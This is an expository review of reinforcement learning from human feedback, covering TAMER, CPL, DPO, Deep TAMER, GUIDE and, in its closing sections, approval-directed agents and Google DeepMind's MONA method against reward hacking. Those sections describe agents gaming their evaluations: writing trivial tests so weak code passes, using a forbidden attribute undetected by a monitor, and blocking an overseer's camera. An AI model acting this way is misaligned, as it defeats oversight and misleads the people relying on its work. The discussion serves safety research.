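A(s, a) = r + V(next state) − V(s)

When the agent goes around a loop, it enters each state as often as it leaves it, so the V terms cancel and the scores add up to the loop's true reward. This holds for any reference policy, as long as the rater keeps using the same one. In the corridor, the loop between cells 1 and 2 scored −5 + 3 = −2 against the random agent. Against the best policy, the same moves score −2 and 0, which also add up to −2.

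Suppose the trainer praises in full but scales criticism down to a fifth. Stepping away in cell 2 then scores −1 instead of −5, and each round of the loop totals +2. Finishing from cell 2 scores 5, but an agent with γ above about 0.84 will shuttle forever rather than finish. An agent with γ = 0 compares 5 with −1 and finishes. So when the signals are consistent advantages, the positive circuit comes from the trainer's bias, not from the foresight in the signals. Exact action values can still mislead an agent that adds them up, as in the toll-road example.

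Comparisons introduce their own bias because they have no natural zero. Adding 1.5 to every fitted advantage does not change any predicted choice between equal-length segments. In the corridor, a step toward the goal would then score 1.5 and a step away from cell 2 would score −0.5, so the loop would earn +1 a round. An agent with γ above about 0.76 would stay in it. The agent that picks the highest-scoring action would be unaffected.

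Knox and colleagues checked this prediction in 1,080 runs on small simulated grids, with artificial raters who chose by regret. They compared an agent that picked the action with the highest fitted number against one that maximized the sum of the numbers. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the result matched the rule that the summing agent never ends the episode if the best loop has a positive total, and always ends it if every loop has a negative total. Which agent did better then depended on whether ending the episode was the right choice. In the other two runs, both were close to optimal.

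One remedy is to let segments continue past the end of the episode, with the agent staying in a final state where the reward is always 0. This gives the fitted numbers a reference point of 0. In the simulations, it moved the best score in each state closer to 0 but not all the way, and Knox and colleagues warn designers against relying on it.

Choosing γ = 0 can lead to worse behaviour if the reference is not the best policy. At a junction with two doors, the left door opens onto a passage three steps from the goal. The right door opens onto a fork, where one branch reaches the goal in one step and the other takes 20. An agent that chooses at random needs 10.5 steps on average from the fork, so relative to random choice the left door has an advantage of +3.75 and the right door −3.75. A myopic agent therefore goes left and reaches the goal in four steps, although the right door and the short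 branch would have taken two. An agent that sums exact advantages with γ = 1 takes the right door, because the short branch adds +9.5. If the reference is the best policy, the right door scores 0 and the left −2, so the myopic agent also takes the right door.

Learning from only the next signal therefore suits regret. When feedback instead compares an agent with its own current behaviour, this approach gives one round of improvement, and the trainer has to revise the standard before the agent can improve further.

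### When the fitted reward contains the future

Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward is often tolerable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar model of the rater. They assume that people judge a segment by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in. When two segments start in the same state and outcomes are deterministic, this rule gives the same choices as judging by regret, because the value of the starting state cancels.

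The difference is that Marklund and colleagues have the program assign a reward to each state, not to each action in a state. They prove that if raters compare single moves from the same state, with enough pairs to link all the states, the fitted reward equals the state's value plus a constant. A state that is useful only as a step toward something else then looks rewarding in itself.

In their example, an agent waits in a common state, passes through a halfway state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of M, and goes back to waiting. Take M = 20 and a chance of 1 in 15 that an attempt to leave the common state succeeds. A full round takes 17 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. With the common state set at 0, the halfway state has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9. An agent that maximizes the average of these values as if they were rewards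 stays in the halfway state, where it gets 16.8 on every step, because a full round would average only 2.1. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst result possible. Partly confusing values with rewards can have the same effect. When M is large and the wait is long, a fitted reward of M/20 in the halfway state is enough to keep the agent there.

With the same numbers, an agent that always moves to the next state with the highest value still goes on to the goal, because 18.9 is higher than 16.8. If the program had learned exact advantages for actions, staying halfway would score about −2.1 each time. The problem comes from using an estimate of the future as a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly.

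Giving the program a number for each action only partly solves the problem. Comparisons between actions from the same state determine only the differences within that state, not its overall level. The program could therefore fit action values or advantages equally well, and only an agent that compares actions within a state could safely use either. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), an earlier paper by Marklund and Van Roy, proposes another solution. If the program models the rater's expectations explicitly, it can recover the rater's goals even when those expectations are wrong.

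### Learning the policy straight from the choices

If raters' choices already show which action is best, the program may not need a reward function at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, built a method (CPL) on this idea. It borrows a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied and a temperature α sets the size of the bonus. In that setting, the advantage against the best policy is

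A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

CPL puts this into the regret model, so a segment's score becomes the discounted sum of α log π for its actions. Training adjusts the policy so that these scores predict the raters' choices. For example, a policy that steps toward the goal 90% of the time gives the two forward steps in the corridor a joint probability of 0.81 and the two backward steps 0.01. With α and γ at 1, the predicted chance that raters choose the forward segment is 0.81 / 0.82, or about 99%.

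Action probabilities in a state must add up to 1, so the program can't add a constant to all its scores. This prevents the offset that caused loops in the fitted reward. Like COACH, CPL changes the policy directly, but it measures the advantage against the best policy, which lets it keep learning from old recordings made by other agents.

On five of six simulated robot-arm tasks, CPL beat a method that first fitted a reward and then planned ahead. Both learned from the robot's measured state, and each segment appeared in only one comparison. When they learned from camera images with the same sparse comparisons, they performed about equally. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the other method, and had less than a quarter of its parameters. A program generated the choices in these tasks using estimated regret, so the results show that CPL works if raters choose as it assumes,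 but they don't show that raters choose this way.

Hejna and colleagues also used real choices, 100 or 500 for each of four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. CPL did far better than two reward-fitting methods on one dataset and far worse on another. They suspect that the choices in the dataset where it did worse did not follow regret, because one person made them all using rules planned in advance. The method also assumes that the designer knows the rater's discount factor, which is hard to learn by asking.

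### Comparisons of language-model answers

Direct Preference Optimization, a common way to fine-tune language models on human choices without a separate reward model, is a special case of CPL. Hejna and colleagues show that the two methods are the same when each segment is a single action and both segments start from the same state. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is a whole reply.

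ChatGPT and similar systems, which do fit a reward model, treated replies the same way. Their developers trained the language model to make each reply score as high as possible, without counting the scores of later replies. Knox and colleagues point out that this amounts to setting γ to 0 in a task with many turns, which makes little sense if the score is a reward to be added up. It does make sense if the score is an advantage. The algorithm is the same under either interpretation, but the explanation of why it works differs.

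For the same reason, ordinary preference data from language models cannot show whether raters judge by reward or by advantage. Each segment is a single reply, so the program fits one number to each reply, and that number could be either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same point and add that, as far as they knew, training pipelines had not widely adopted comparisons of several turns.

Recent papers have mostly argued about the assumption or built on it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats human feedback as inherently prospective and derives a fine-tuning method from regret, whose use it justifies on conceptual grounds. *SP3O* (2026), which learns from choices between segments without a reward model, takes a position between the two assumptions and objects that the regret model requires raters to know or estimate the advantage.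 *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) accepts the case against summed reward but says it is unclear how people judge.

A direct test on language models would need conversations that stop before a response's later benefits appear. Suppose a user asks for help with a contract without saying which country they live in. One assistant guesses the country and gives a full answer, and the other asks. Raters who see only this exchange should prefer the guess if they judge what the user has received so far, and the question if they consider where the conversation is heading. The preference for the question should weaken if the researchers tell raters that the user will leave without answering it.

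## How good agents trained only on human feedback became

An agent that learns only from a trainer's feedback usually becomes competent within minutes and then stops improving. Programs that optimize a game's own score learn much more slowly at first but often end up far better. Still, some agents trained only on feedback have outplayed their trainers, so the trainer's skill at the task is not an upper limit on the agent's.

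### Tetris and Mountain Car

In the 2009 Tetris study, TAMER agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's score:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, a method that learns values | 5 | 50 | 120 |
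| Policy iteration | No learning until game 100 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | No learning until game 500 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Policy search by the cross-entropy method | No learning until game 100 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm needed 1,000 times as many games as TAMER and eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. The figure for policy iteration is uncertain because Knox and Stone put its peak at about 50 games in their text. Policy iteration also started from hand-set weights that already cleared about 30 lines a game.

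The count of three games leaves out the trainers' own learning. Each trainer first taught two practice agents, and the study reports results only for the third. Knox and Stone's instructions allowed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session.

A game of Tetris takes very little computation, so an agent can easily play 3,000 of them. Knox and Stone had in mind tasks where failures do damage, such as driving, where an agent cannot learn by crashing into barriers. In such tasks, how quickly an agent becomes competent may matter more than how good it is after thousands of attempts.

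In Mountain Car the gap was much smaller. Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 episodes, and the researchers analysed the second and third. They compared these agents with SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns action values from the programmed reward, here −1 per time step. They tuned one version of SARSA to do well over the first three episodes and another over the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout and the second for the first five episodes, after which the second performed about as well as they did.

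Results depended on the trainer. Agents taught by the best five trainers beat both versions of SARSA throughout, and those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

### Learning to bowl from the screen

TAMER's early successes relied on features a programmer had chosen, such as the number of covered holes in Tetris. Deep TAMER instead learned from the raw screen of the Atari game Bowling. Warnell and colleagues gave it the two most recent images, which together contain 51,200 numbers, and made three changes to the algorithm.

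The first was to train part of a neural network in advance to compress game images, here into 100 numbers, and then freeze it, as Deep COACH later did. Only a small network on top of it, with roughly 2,000 weights, had to learn from the trainer's signals.

The second change in Deep TAMER is that it compares the signal with the prediction for each recent step separately. The 2009 version of TAMER compares the signal with one blended prediction for all of those steps. Suppose three steps share the credit equally, the model predicts 3, 0 and 0 for them, and the trainer sends +1. The blended prediction is already 1, so the 2009 version changes nothing, while Deep TAMER moves all three predictions toward 1.

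Deep TAMER also stores every signal and learns from it repeatedly. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, and trainers sent a signal roughly every 25 steps. The agent updated its model after each new signal, and also every 10 steps using stored signals. A 15-minute session produced around 1,000 signals.

Each of the nine trainers played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' average. After 15 minutes, it was also higher than that of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainers, and the other three roughly matched them.

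Two standard deep reinforcement learning programs learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Even after days of training, such programs had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Programs that learned from the score far surpassed human training in Tetris, but they never caught up in Bowling. Warnell and colleagues suggest that Bowling's reward comes too rarely to learn from, because many moves pass before any pins fall.

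Deep TAMER's success in Bowling provides little evidence about whether trainers look ahead, because they tended to wait until the pins had fallen before responding, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues spread credit evenly over delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which gives more than half of it to that range, so feedback on the result was still credited to the throw. In a small comparison, agents learned less well with a distribution from the original TAMER work that gives the same range only about 1% of the credit.

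### How an agent can beat its trainer

Judging a throw in Bowling is much easier than making one, because the player has to choose where to stand, when to release the ball and when to make it spin, while the trainer only has to watch how many pins fall. A trainer who can't time a spin can still recognize a good one, and the agent tries enough throws for the trainer to find some worth praising.

A trainer's mistakes also partly cancel out. If a trainer judges a move correctly 80% of the time, makes errors independently, and comments on the same choice nine times, the majority of those comments will be right about 98% of the time. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, a player who gets each one right 80% of the time will finish it in 11% of attempts. An agent that follows the majority of the comments has about an 82% chance of learning the whole sequence correctly. It then repeats what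 it has learned on every attempt, because it always takes the action with the highest prediction.

Averaging feedback signals removes only mistakes that vary from one signal to the next. If a trainer always praises a weak opening move because it looks safe, the agent learns that mistake more firmly from nine signals than from one.

In Bowling, six of the nine agents beat the trainers, but the trainers were near-beginners who had played only two games each. The comparison with the professional tester is more impressive, although it rests on Bowling alone, a game whose results appear within seconds.

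In Tetris, it is much harder for a trainer to see which of two good agents is better. A standard board is ten cells wide and every piece fills four, so clearing a line takes two and a half pieces on average. A game with 66 cleared lines lasts around 200 pieces, and one with 586,103 lines lasts about 1.5 million, which would take 17 days at one piece per second. At that speed, a trainer sees at most 900 pieces in a 15-minute session. That is enough to tell a careless agent from a careful one, but not to see which of two careful styles survives longer, so the trainer would have to judge that from the shape of the board. The agent can surpass its trainer's play only as far as the trainer can recognize an improvement, so the trainer's foresight matters here. Limiting an agent to what its overseer can judge can also reduce performance in language-model training, as the next section describes.

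### What holds the agents back

Knox and Stone (2010) write in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* that human feedback is flawed because people make mistakes, often have low standards and get bored.

The Tetris study gives the clearest evidence that trainers settle for a moderate result. Most of them stopped after a few games because they saw no room for improvement. Their agents were clearing dozens of lines when hundreds of thousands are possible, so the trainers were wrong about the game, though they may have been right that they couldn't teach their agents to play better. The average score peaked in game 9, after most trainers had stopped, but mainly because one agent cleared 809 lines, which added 90 to the average of the nine agents.

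Fading praise makes this worse, because the agent gets the fewest signals when it needs the finest corrections.

Even a willing trainer has limited time. Deep TAMER stores the trainer's feedback and reuses it, which lets an agent learn more from the same session, and later work has continued training after the trainer has left. Ji and Chen trained better agents from the same recorded ratings by processing them differently. Some apparent limits of human feedback therefore come from how well the algorithm uses it.

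Sometimes the agent's model cannot represent what the trainer is teaching. When Warnell and colleagues had nine trainers use the original TAMER, with a linear model, on the Bowling images, the agents learned no useful policy. The researchers blame the linear model, which is plausible because no single pixel has a fixed meaning. But Deep TAMER, which uses a deep network instead, also learned from each signal many times and compared it with each step separately, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the network.

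Nobody has separated these causes in Tetris either. A researcher could find out how much the model limited the agents by using policy search to tune the weights of TAMER's 22 features to the game's score. If the tuned policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, the features would have been good enough, and the shortfall would have come from the trainers or from how the algorithm used their signals.

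The trainer may also not know a better strategy, and TAMER does not explore to find one. Far-sighted agents that learn the goal might find better routes on their own, but so far experiments have shown only that they can cope with changes in a small grid. The most useful evidence comes from giving an agent the programmed reward as well. If its final performance then exceeds what it reached with the trainer alone, the reward supplied something the trainer's signals lacked.

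### Adding a programmed reward

Knox and Stone describe human feedback and programmed reward as complementary. Human feedback is rich in information but flawed, while programmed reward is correct by definition but gives little information about any single move. In chess, for example, every move before the last earns a reward of 0. In Mountain Car, they tested eight ways of using finished models of trainers' signals to help SARSA learn from the programmed reward over 500 episodes. They used two models, one from a trainer with typical results and one from the best of the 19 trainers.

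The table compares the combined agents with SARSA alone, for agents that started with low estimates of every action's value:

| How SARSA used the model of the trainer's signals | Final performance | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Added it to the action values only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Better | Best of the eight |
| Let the TAMER agent choose the action, with a falling probability | Better | Better |
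| Added it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better | Better |
| Added a fixed multiple of it to the action values throughout | Better | Better |
| Started learning from action values copied from it | Better | Not consistently better |
| Rewarded moves to states where it predicted more praise | Slightly better | Little effect |
| Added "do what the TAMER agent would do" as an extra action | No better | Worse with the typical trainer, better with the best one |
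| Gave it to SARSA as an extra input | No better | Worse |

The four most successful methods beat the typical trainer's TAMER agent in both total reward and final performance, and their final performance was also better than that of the best trainer's agent. Three of them multiplied the trainer's influence by 0.98 after every episode, which left 13% of it after 100 episodes and almost none after 500. The trainer therefore guided the agent's early exploration, while its final behavior depended on the programmed reward.

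When Knox and Stone ran SARSA alone for 1,000 episodes, most of the combined methods that had beaten it after 500 still performed better. So the human signals seem to have sped up learning and also helped the agent find policies it would not easily have found alone.

The two methods that did worst both changed the inputs or actions that SARSA learned about. Knox and Stone had tuned SARSA's settings before adding these methods, and suspect the settings no longer suited it. The extra input had a further problem because changing its weight altered the estimates for all situations.

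Starting SARSA with high estimates also caused problems, although it worked better when SARSA ran alone. If every action value starts at 0 and the true values are around −100, each action looks worse as soon as the agent tries it. The trainer's model pushes the agent toward good actions, so their estimates fall first and the untried actions look better by comparison. Starting at about −120 reversed the effect.

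Rewarding moves toward states with more predicted praise had very little effect. The method scores each state by the highest signal the model predicts there and adds a reward whenever that score rises. If trainers reported action values in the corridor, the scores would be −3, −2 and −1, and every step toward the goal would earn a bonus of 1. If they gave +1 for the right move everywhere, all three scores would be 1 and no step would earn a bonus. If they reported advantages measured against the best policy, the scores would also be equal, all 0. Knox and Stone conclude that the signals contain information about which action is better in a state but hardly any about which state is better. They add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use comparisons between states.

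Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, retested the four successful methods in Mountain Car and in the pole-balancing task Cart Pole. The two methods that influence only the choice of action worked best in both tasks. One adds the trainer's model to the action values when the agent chooses an action, and the other sometimes lets the TAMER agent choose. Adding the model to the reward was the weakest of the four, and in Cart Pole it made no significant difference to SARSA even at the best setting they tried.

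This surprised people who thought of human praise as a natural addition to reward. Changing the reward changes what the agent learns about the task, whereas influencing its choices affects only which experiences it learns from. In the second case, if the trainer recommends a bad action, SARSA can try it, learn its true value from the programmed reward and stop taking it once the trainer's influence has faded. The Cart Pole result relies on signals from one trainer, who was also one of the researchers.

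The algorithm in the 2012 paper also let the trainer step in at any time while the agent was learning from reward. It increased the trainer's influence in situations similar to those the trainer had recently commented on and let it decline elsewhere. Otherwise, a model trained on feedback from a few situations could have distorted the agent's choices everywhere.

Griffith and others took another approach in 2013, called policy shaping, which is the source of the Advise algorithm described earlier. It multiplies Advise's estimate of the probability that an action is right by the probability the reward learner gives the same action. Suppose exactly one of two actions is right, and the reward learner gives the first a probability of 70%. A trainer who is correct 90% of the time has approved the second once. The products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the agent picks the second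 action 79% of the time. If the reward learner later gives the first action a probability of 99%, the agent picks the second only 8% of the time with the same single approval.

Knox and Stone's methods reduce the trainer's influence over time, but this method does not. The reward learner outweighs the trainer only once it is confident enough, so a trainer who has approved a bad action ten times can hold the agent back for a long time. Griffith and others tested the method in Pac-Man and Frogger and found it robust to rare and inconsistent feedback, but their simulated teacher made random errors at a known rate, which are the errors that averaging handles best.

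### Fifty trainers and harder games

Zhang and colleagues tested *GUIDE*, which adds live human ratings to a game's own reward, with 50 adults who had no prior knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. They compared GUIDE with a version of Deep TAMER they had adapted to continuous actions, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's reward.

In the study's version of Bowling, all the methods performed similarly, with GUIDE slightly ahead. They differed more in the two maze tasks, finding a treasure and catching a hiding opponent. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than Deep TAMER's after the same amount of human time. GUIDE also reached the level of ordinary reinforcement learning in half the training time.

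Deep TAMER learned only from the trainer's signals, so this gap shows how far such an agent can fall behind one that can also use the game's reward. It does not show that myopic learning is worse. The targets in the mazes are also hidden, so a trainer may have little basis for judging whether a turn leads to the treasure.

Part of GUIDE's advantage was that human feedback helped its agents learn to explore sooner. After two minutes of feedback, they explored the treasure maze more efficiently than agents without a trainer, but by the end both groups explored at about the same rate.

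Trainers also took six short tests, including mentally rotating shapes, predicting how a ball would move and reacting to a colour change. People with higher scores tended to train better agents, and the tests of mental rotation and fitting shapes together were the best predictors. The paper reports a correlation above 1 for this link, which is impossible, so only its direction is usable. That direction is what one would expect if a trainer's ability to judge what is happening limits how good the agent can become.

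Ji and Chen then asked what an agent could still learn from those ratings after the trainers had left. GUIDE had fitted a model to predict each rating directly. Ji and Chen's method, *Pref-GUIDE*, instead compares ratings given close together, assuming that a person's standards stay roughly constant over five seconds. It takes ten consecutive ratings, forms all 45 pairs and records which behaviour in each pair scored higher, or no preference if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale. It then trains a reward model on the pairs.

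For the 15 trainers with the best test scores, this method beat GUIDE's in all three games. Across all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze because some people's ratings were too inconsistent to yield reliable pairs.

A second version lets the 50 reward models vote on every pair and trains a new model on the average vote. This gave the best results in each group of trainers. In both maze tasks, it also beat agents trained on an expert-designed reward that rewarded exploring and getting closer to the target. Performance with that reward was meant as an approximate upper limit, and Zhang and colleagues' agents had not reached it. The 15 people with the lowest test scores cast about 30% of the winning votes, in line with their share of the group, so the gain did not come from a few good judges.

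Voting across people works like averaging one trainer's repeated comments, with the advantage that different people rarely make the same mistake at the same moment. Voting would not help when most of the 50 trainers misjudged a strategy. It also takes far more human attention. The 50 trainers each spent ten minutes on each maze task, more than eight hours per task in total, whereas one person taught a Deep TAMER agent to bowl in 15 minutes. The agents had also learned from the game's reward before the trainers left, so the result does not show what 50 people could teach an agent from their feedback alone.

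## Training agents on an overseer's approval of each step

A Tetris agent trained on human feedback can improve only as far as its trainer can judge, which is a drawback in that game. Some AI safety researchers want to deliberately impose the same limit on far more capable agents. An agent that takes only steps that make sense to its overseer is less likely to learn a harmful plan that the overseer would not notice.

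Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, a web essay on Arbital, he imagines an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. TAMER had used almost the same rule since 2008, but it predicts key presses that a trainer actually sends, usually within a second or so of the action. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so he can oversee many agents at once, and Arthur can try to predict what he would conclude after hours of work with assistants and powerful computers.

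If the agent, Arthur, plays chess, it makes the moves that its overseer, Hugh, thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepts that the less able of the two limits the quality of each decision. But Hugh could rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next, and Christiano argues that a system making billions of them could be much smarter than Hugh. In return for the limit, he expects mistakes to be milder. A machine with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from people who might correct it. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does careless work, and people would soon notice.

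Arthur's behaviour still depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for a needless detour and −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of driving falls to about −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. The first scheme corresponds to feedback that means "that is what I would have done", and the second to action values. Agents trained under either scheme learn the same route in a small grid, but they behave differently when some mistakes are far worse than others.

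### MONA's objective

Christiano's essay contains no experiments, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind and tested it. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They worry most about hacks that require at least two steps. Early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations that no overseer understands.

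An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest expected return:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ [ r(sᵢ, a) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, π(sᵢ₊₂)) + … ]

A MONA agent drops every later term and adds an approval reward for the current step:

π(sᵢ) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) ]

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for what the step achieves, which is often 0 until the task is finished. The approval reward rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Christiano was less strict about this and listed hindsight among the resources Hugh could use.

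In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two sources of an agent's foresight. It can come from the reward, when a person scores a step by its expected usefulness, or from the optimization, when the algorithm adds up later rewards. MONA uses only the first. AI developers already score individual steps of an agent's work, a practice called process supervision. But if the algorithm then sums the scores over the whole task, the agent can still learn to accept a lower score on one step for a larger reward later.

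In the corridor, suppose the overseer's approval of each step equals the value of the cell it leads to, on the pessimistic assumption that the agent will move at random afterwards. The two terms then add up to the random agent's action values, which in cell 1 are −7 for stepping toward the goal and −13 for stepping away. The agent therefore walks straight to the goal, which is better than the overseer assumed.

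Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version. If the approval is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert in every state. MONA can therefore outperform an agent that only imitates the expert. But it makes only one round of improvement, which was not enough to find the shorter route in the earlier example with two doors.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

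The paper's main theorem uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could do better by controlling that thing directly. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximizing.

According to the theorem, a MONA agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the state that the action directly affects and over the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward until the end of the task. The proof traces the paths of arrows from the action to the rewards it is chosen to maximize. For an ordinary agent, these paths run through each later state to that state's reward. A MONA agent's action is not chosen to maximize later rewards, so none of these paths pass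 through a later state.

A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by using one step to make a later reward easier to collect. It can still gain by making the current step look better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this includes manipulating the overseer. The result also assumes that the overseer scores each step without waiting to see what happens next. If the overseer waits, later states affect the approval reward, and the agent again has a reason to influence them.

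### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks designed to make multi-step reward hacking possible. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in their horizon.

**Writing tests, then code.** The agent, a language model called Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain English. In the first step it wrote ten tests that a correct solution should pass, and in the second it wrote the solution. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The score for the code was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because the model already solved such problems well, which would have left little for training to improve.

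Over ten random seeds, the ordinary agent earned high rewards, but separate, better tests showed that its code was poor. On a problem that required sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward but wrote better code, and its solution to the same problem sorted the list.

On the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why a short-sighted agent would not write trivial tests too, since they are just as correct. Lindner thinks the main reason is that the rater slightly favoured thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

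Suppose, using invented scores, that the rater gives thorough tests 1.0 and repetitive ones 0.9, and that the agent's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the repetitive ones. Test-writing counted for a tenth as much as code, so the ordinary agent would get 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 for repetitive ones, and it writes repetitive tests. The MONA agent compares only the scores for the tests themselves, 0.1 and 0.09, and writes thorough ones. If the rater had scored both kinds equally, the MONA agent's reward would have favored neither, and its earlier training would have determined which it wrote. The experiment shows that removing later rewards removes the incentive to cheat, but also that the rater must score the better behavior at least slightly higher.

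**Loan decisions.** The same model read an invented loan application, wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that referred to nationality. In the training data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 per decision.

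The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while hardly ever triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score dropped sharply, so it was using the forbidden attribute. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score. Both results held across five seeds.

The monitor's score seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the outcome was much the same. The loan task is therefore good evidence for MONA's myopic optimization but weak evidence for its non-myopic approval.

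The third task let the researchers vary the quality of the overseer's foresight. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole, minus 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could get both boxes in by first pushing one in front of the camera to block its view. If the intended solution takes 10 steps and this hack takes 25, they earn 0.90 and 1.75, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

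The approval came from the value function of a policy that behaved as intended, with random noise added to imitate a less perceptive overseer. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. Noisier approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but some intermediate horizon still gave good performance without hacking, even with a lot of noise. Agents trained without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task but hacked less than agents with very noisy approval.

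These results came from exact planning over the whole grid. Neural networks trained by trial and error behaved the same way in ten runs of each method. When MONA training started from a network that already blocked the camera every time, the network unlearned the hack. MONA therefore changes the agent's incentives as well as which strategies it tries.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had questioned this approach in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. To approve a step, an overseer has to imagine where it leads, and Ngo argued that an agent can exploit this imagined future much as an ordinary agent exploits a real one. Filan retells Ngo's example of an AI that is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and expects the finished book to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. The overseer approves this step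 and each later one, so myopic training ends up rewarding a long-term plan.

Ngo also showed that short-sighted and far-sighted training can be equivalent. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of an action. An agent with discount factor γ that receives the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

has the same best actions as a myopic agent that maximizes M, because the subtracted term cancels the value of the next state. In the corridor, if M is the action value under the best policy and γ is 1, stepping toward the goal from cell 1 gives −2 − (−1) = −1 and stepping away gives −4 − (−3) = −1. The formula has recovered the original penalty of −1 per step.

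If the two kinds of training can have the same best policy, the safety of approval must come from the overseer's judgement of each step, not from a low γ. The conversion also makes the agent work out which steps deserve credit for later rewards, which the overseer had already done. In practice, most designers would write a reward for outcomes directly instead of converting approval scores, and a small error in such a reward can make an extreme plan the best one.

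Ngo also argues that approving each step is harder than rewarding outcomes. When an agent sends an email in a negotiation, an overseer who rewards outcomes can wait for the reply, but one who gives approval has to judge the email when the agent sends it. This judgment is harder when the agent's strategy is more novel.

Lindner's argument in the interview only partly addresses the book example. He says that a multi-step hack would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest plan, and the first steps of a hack usually look odd. The overseer doesn't have to understand the hack, only to score an odd step slightly lower than a sensible one. He accepts that a sufficiently capable system might find a hack that looks good, but says training would not push it to look for one across several steps. This is persuasive for blocking a camera, which is a strange thing to do on the way to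 a hole, but less so for the book, where every paragraph may look fine.

Ngo also warned that training an agent short-sightedly doesn't ensure it reasons short-sightedly. Farquhar and colleagues call this a reasonable concern in their blog post. An agent may have picked up long-term goals in training that differ from its reward, and could use a single step to commit itself to pursuing them later. MONA gives it no incentive to do this, but doesn't prevent it.

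### When the approval includes the outcome

Ngo discussed a compromise that he calls semi-myopic training, in which the overseer watches the whole attempt and then scores each step separately. The overseer therefore has to guess much less about where each step will lead. But if the early steps mislead the overseer about how the attempt turned out, they all receive undeserved approval, as they would in ordinary training.

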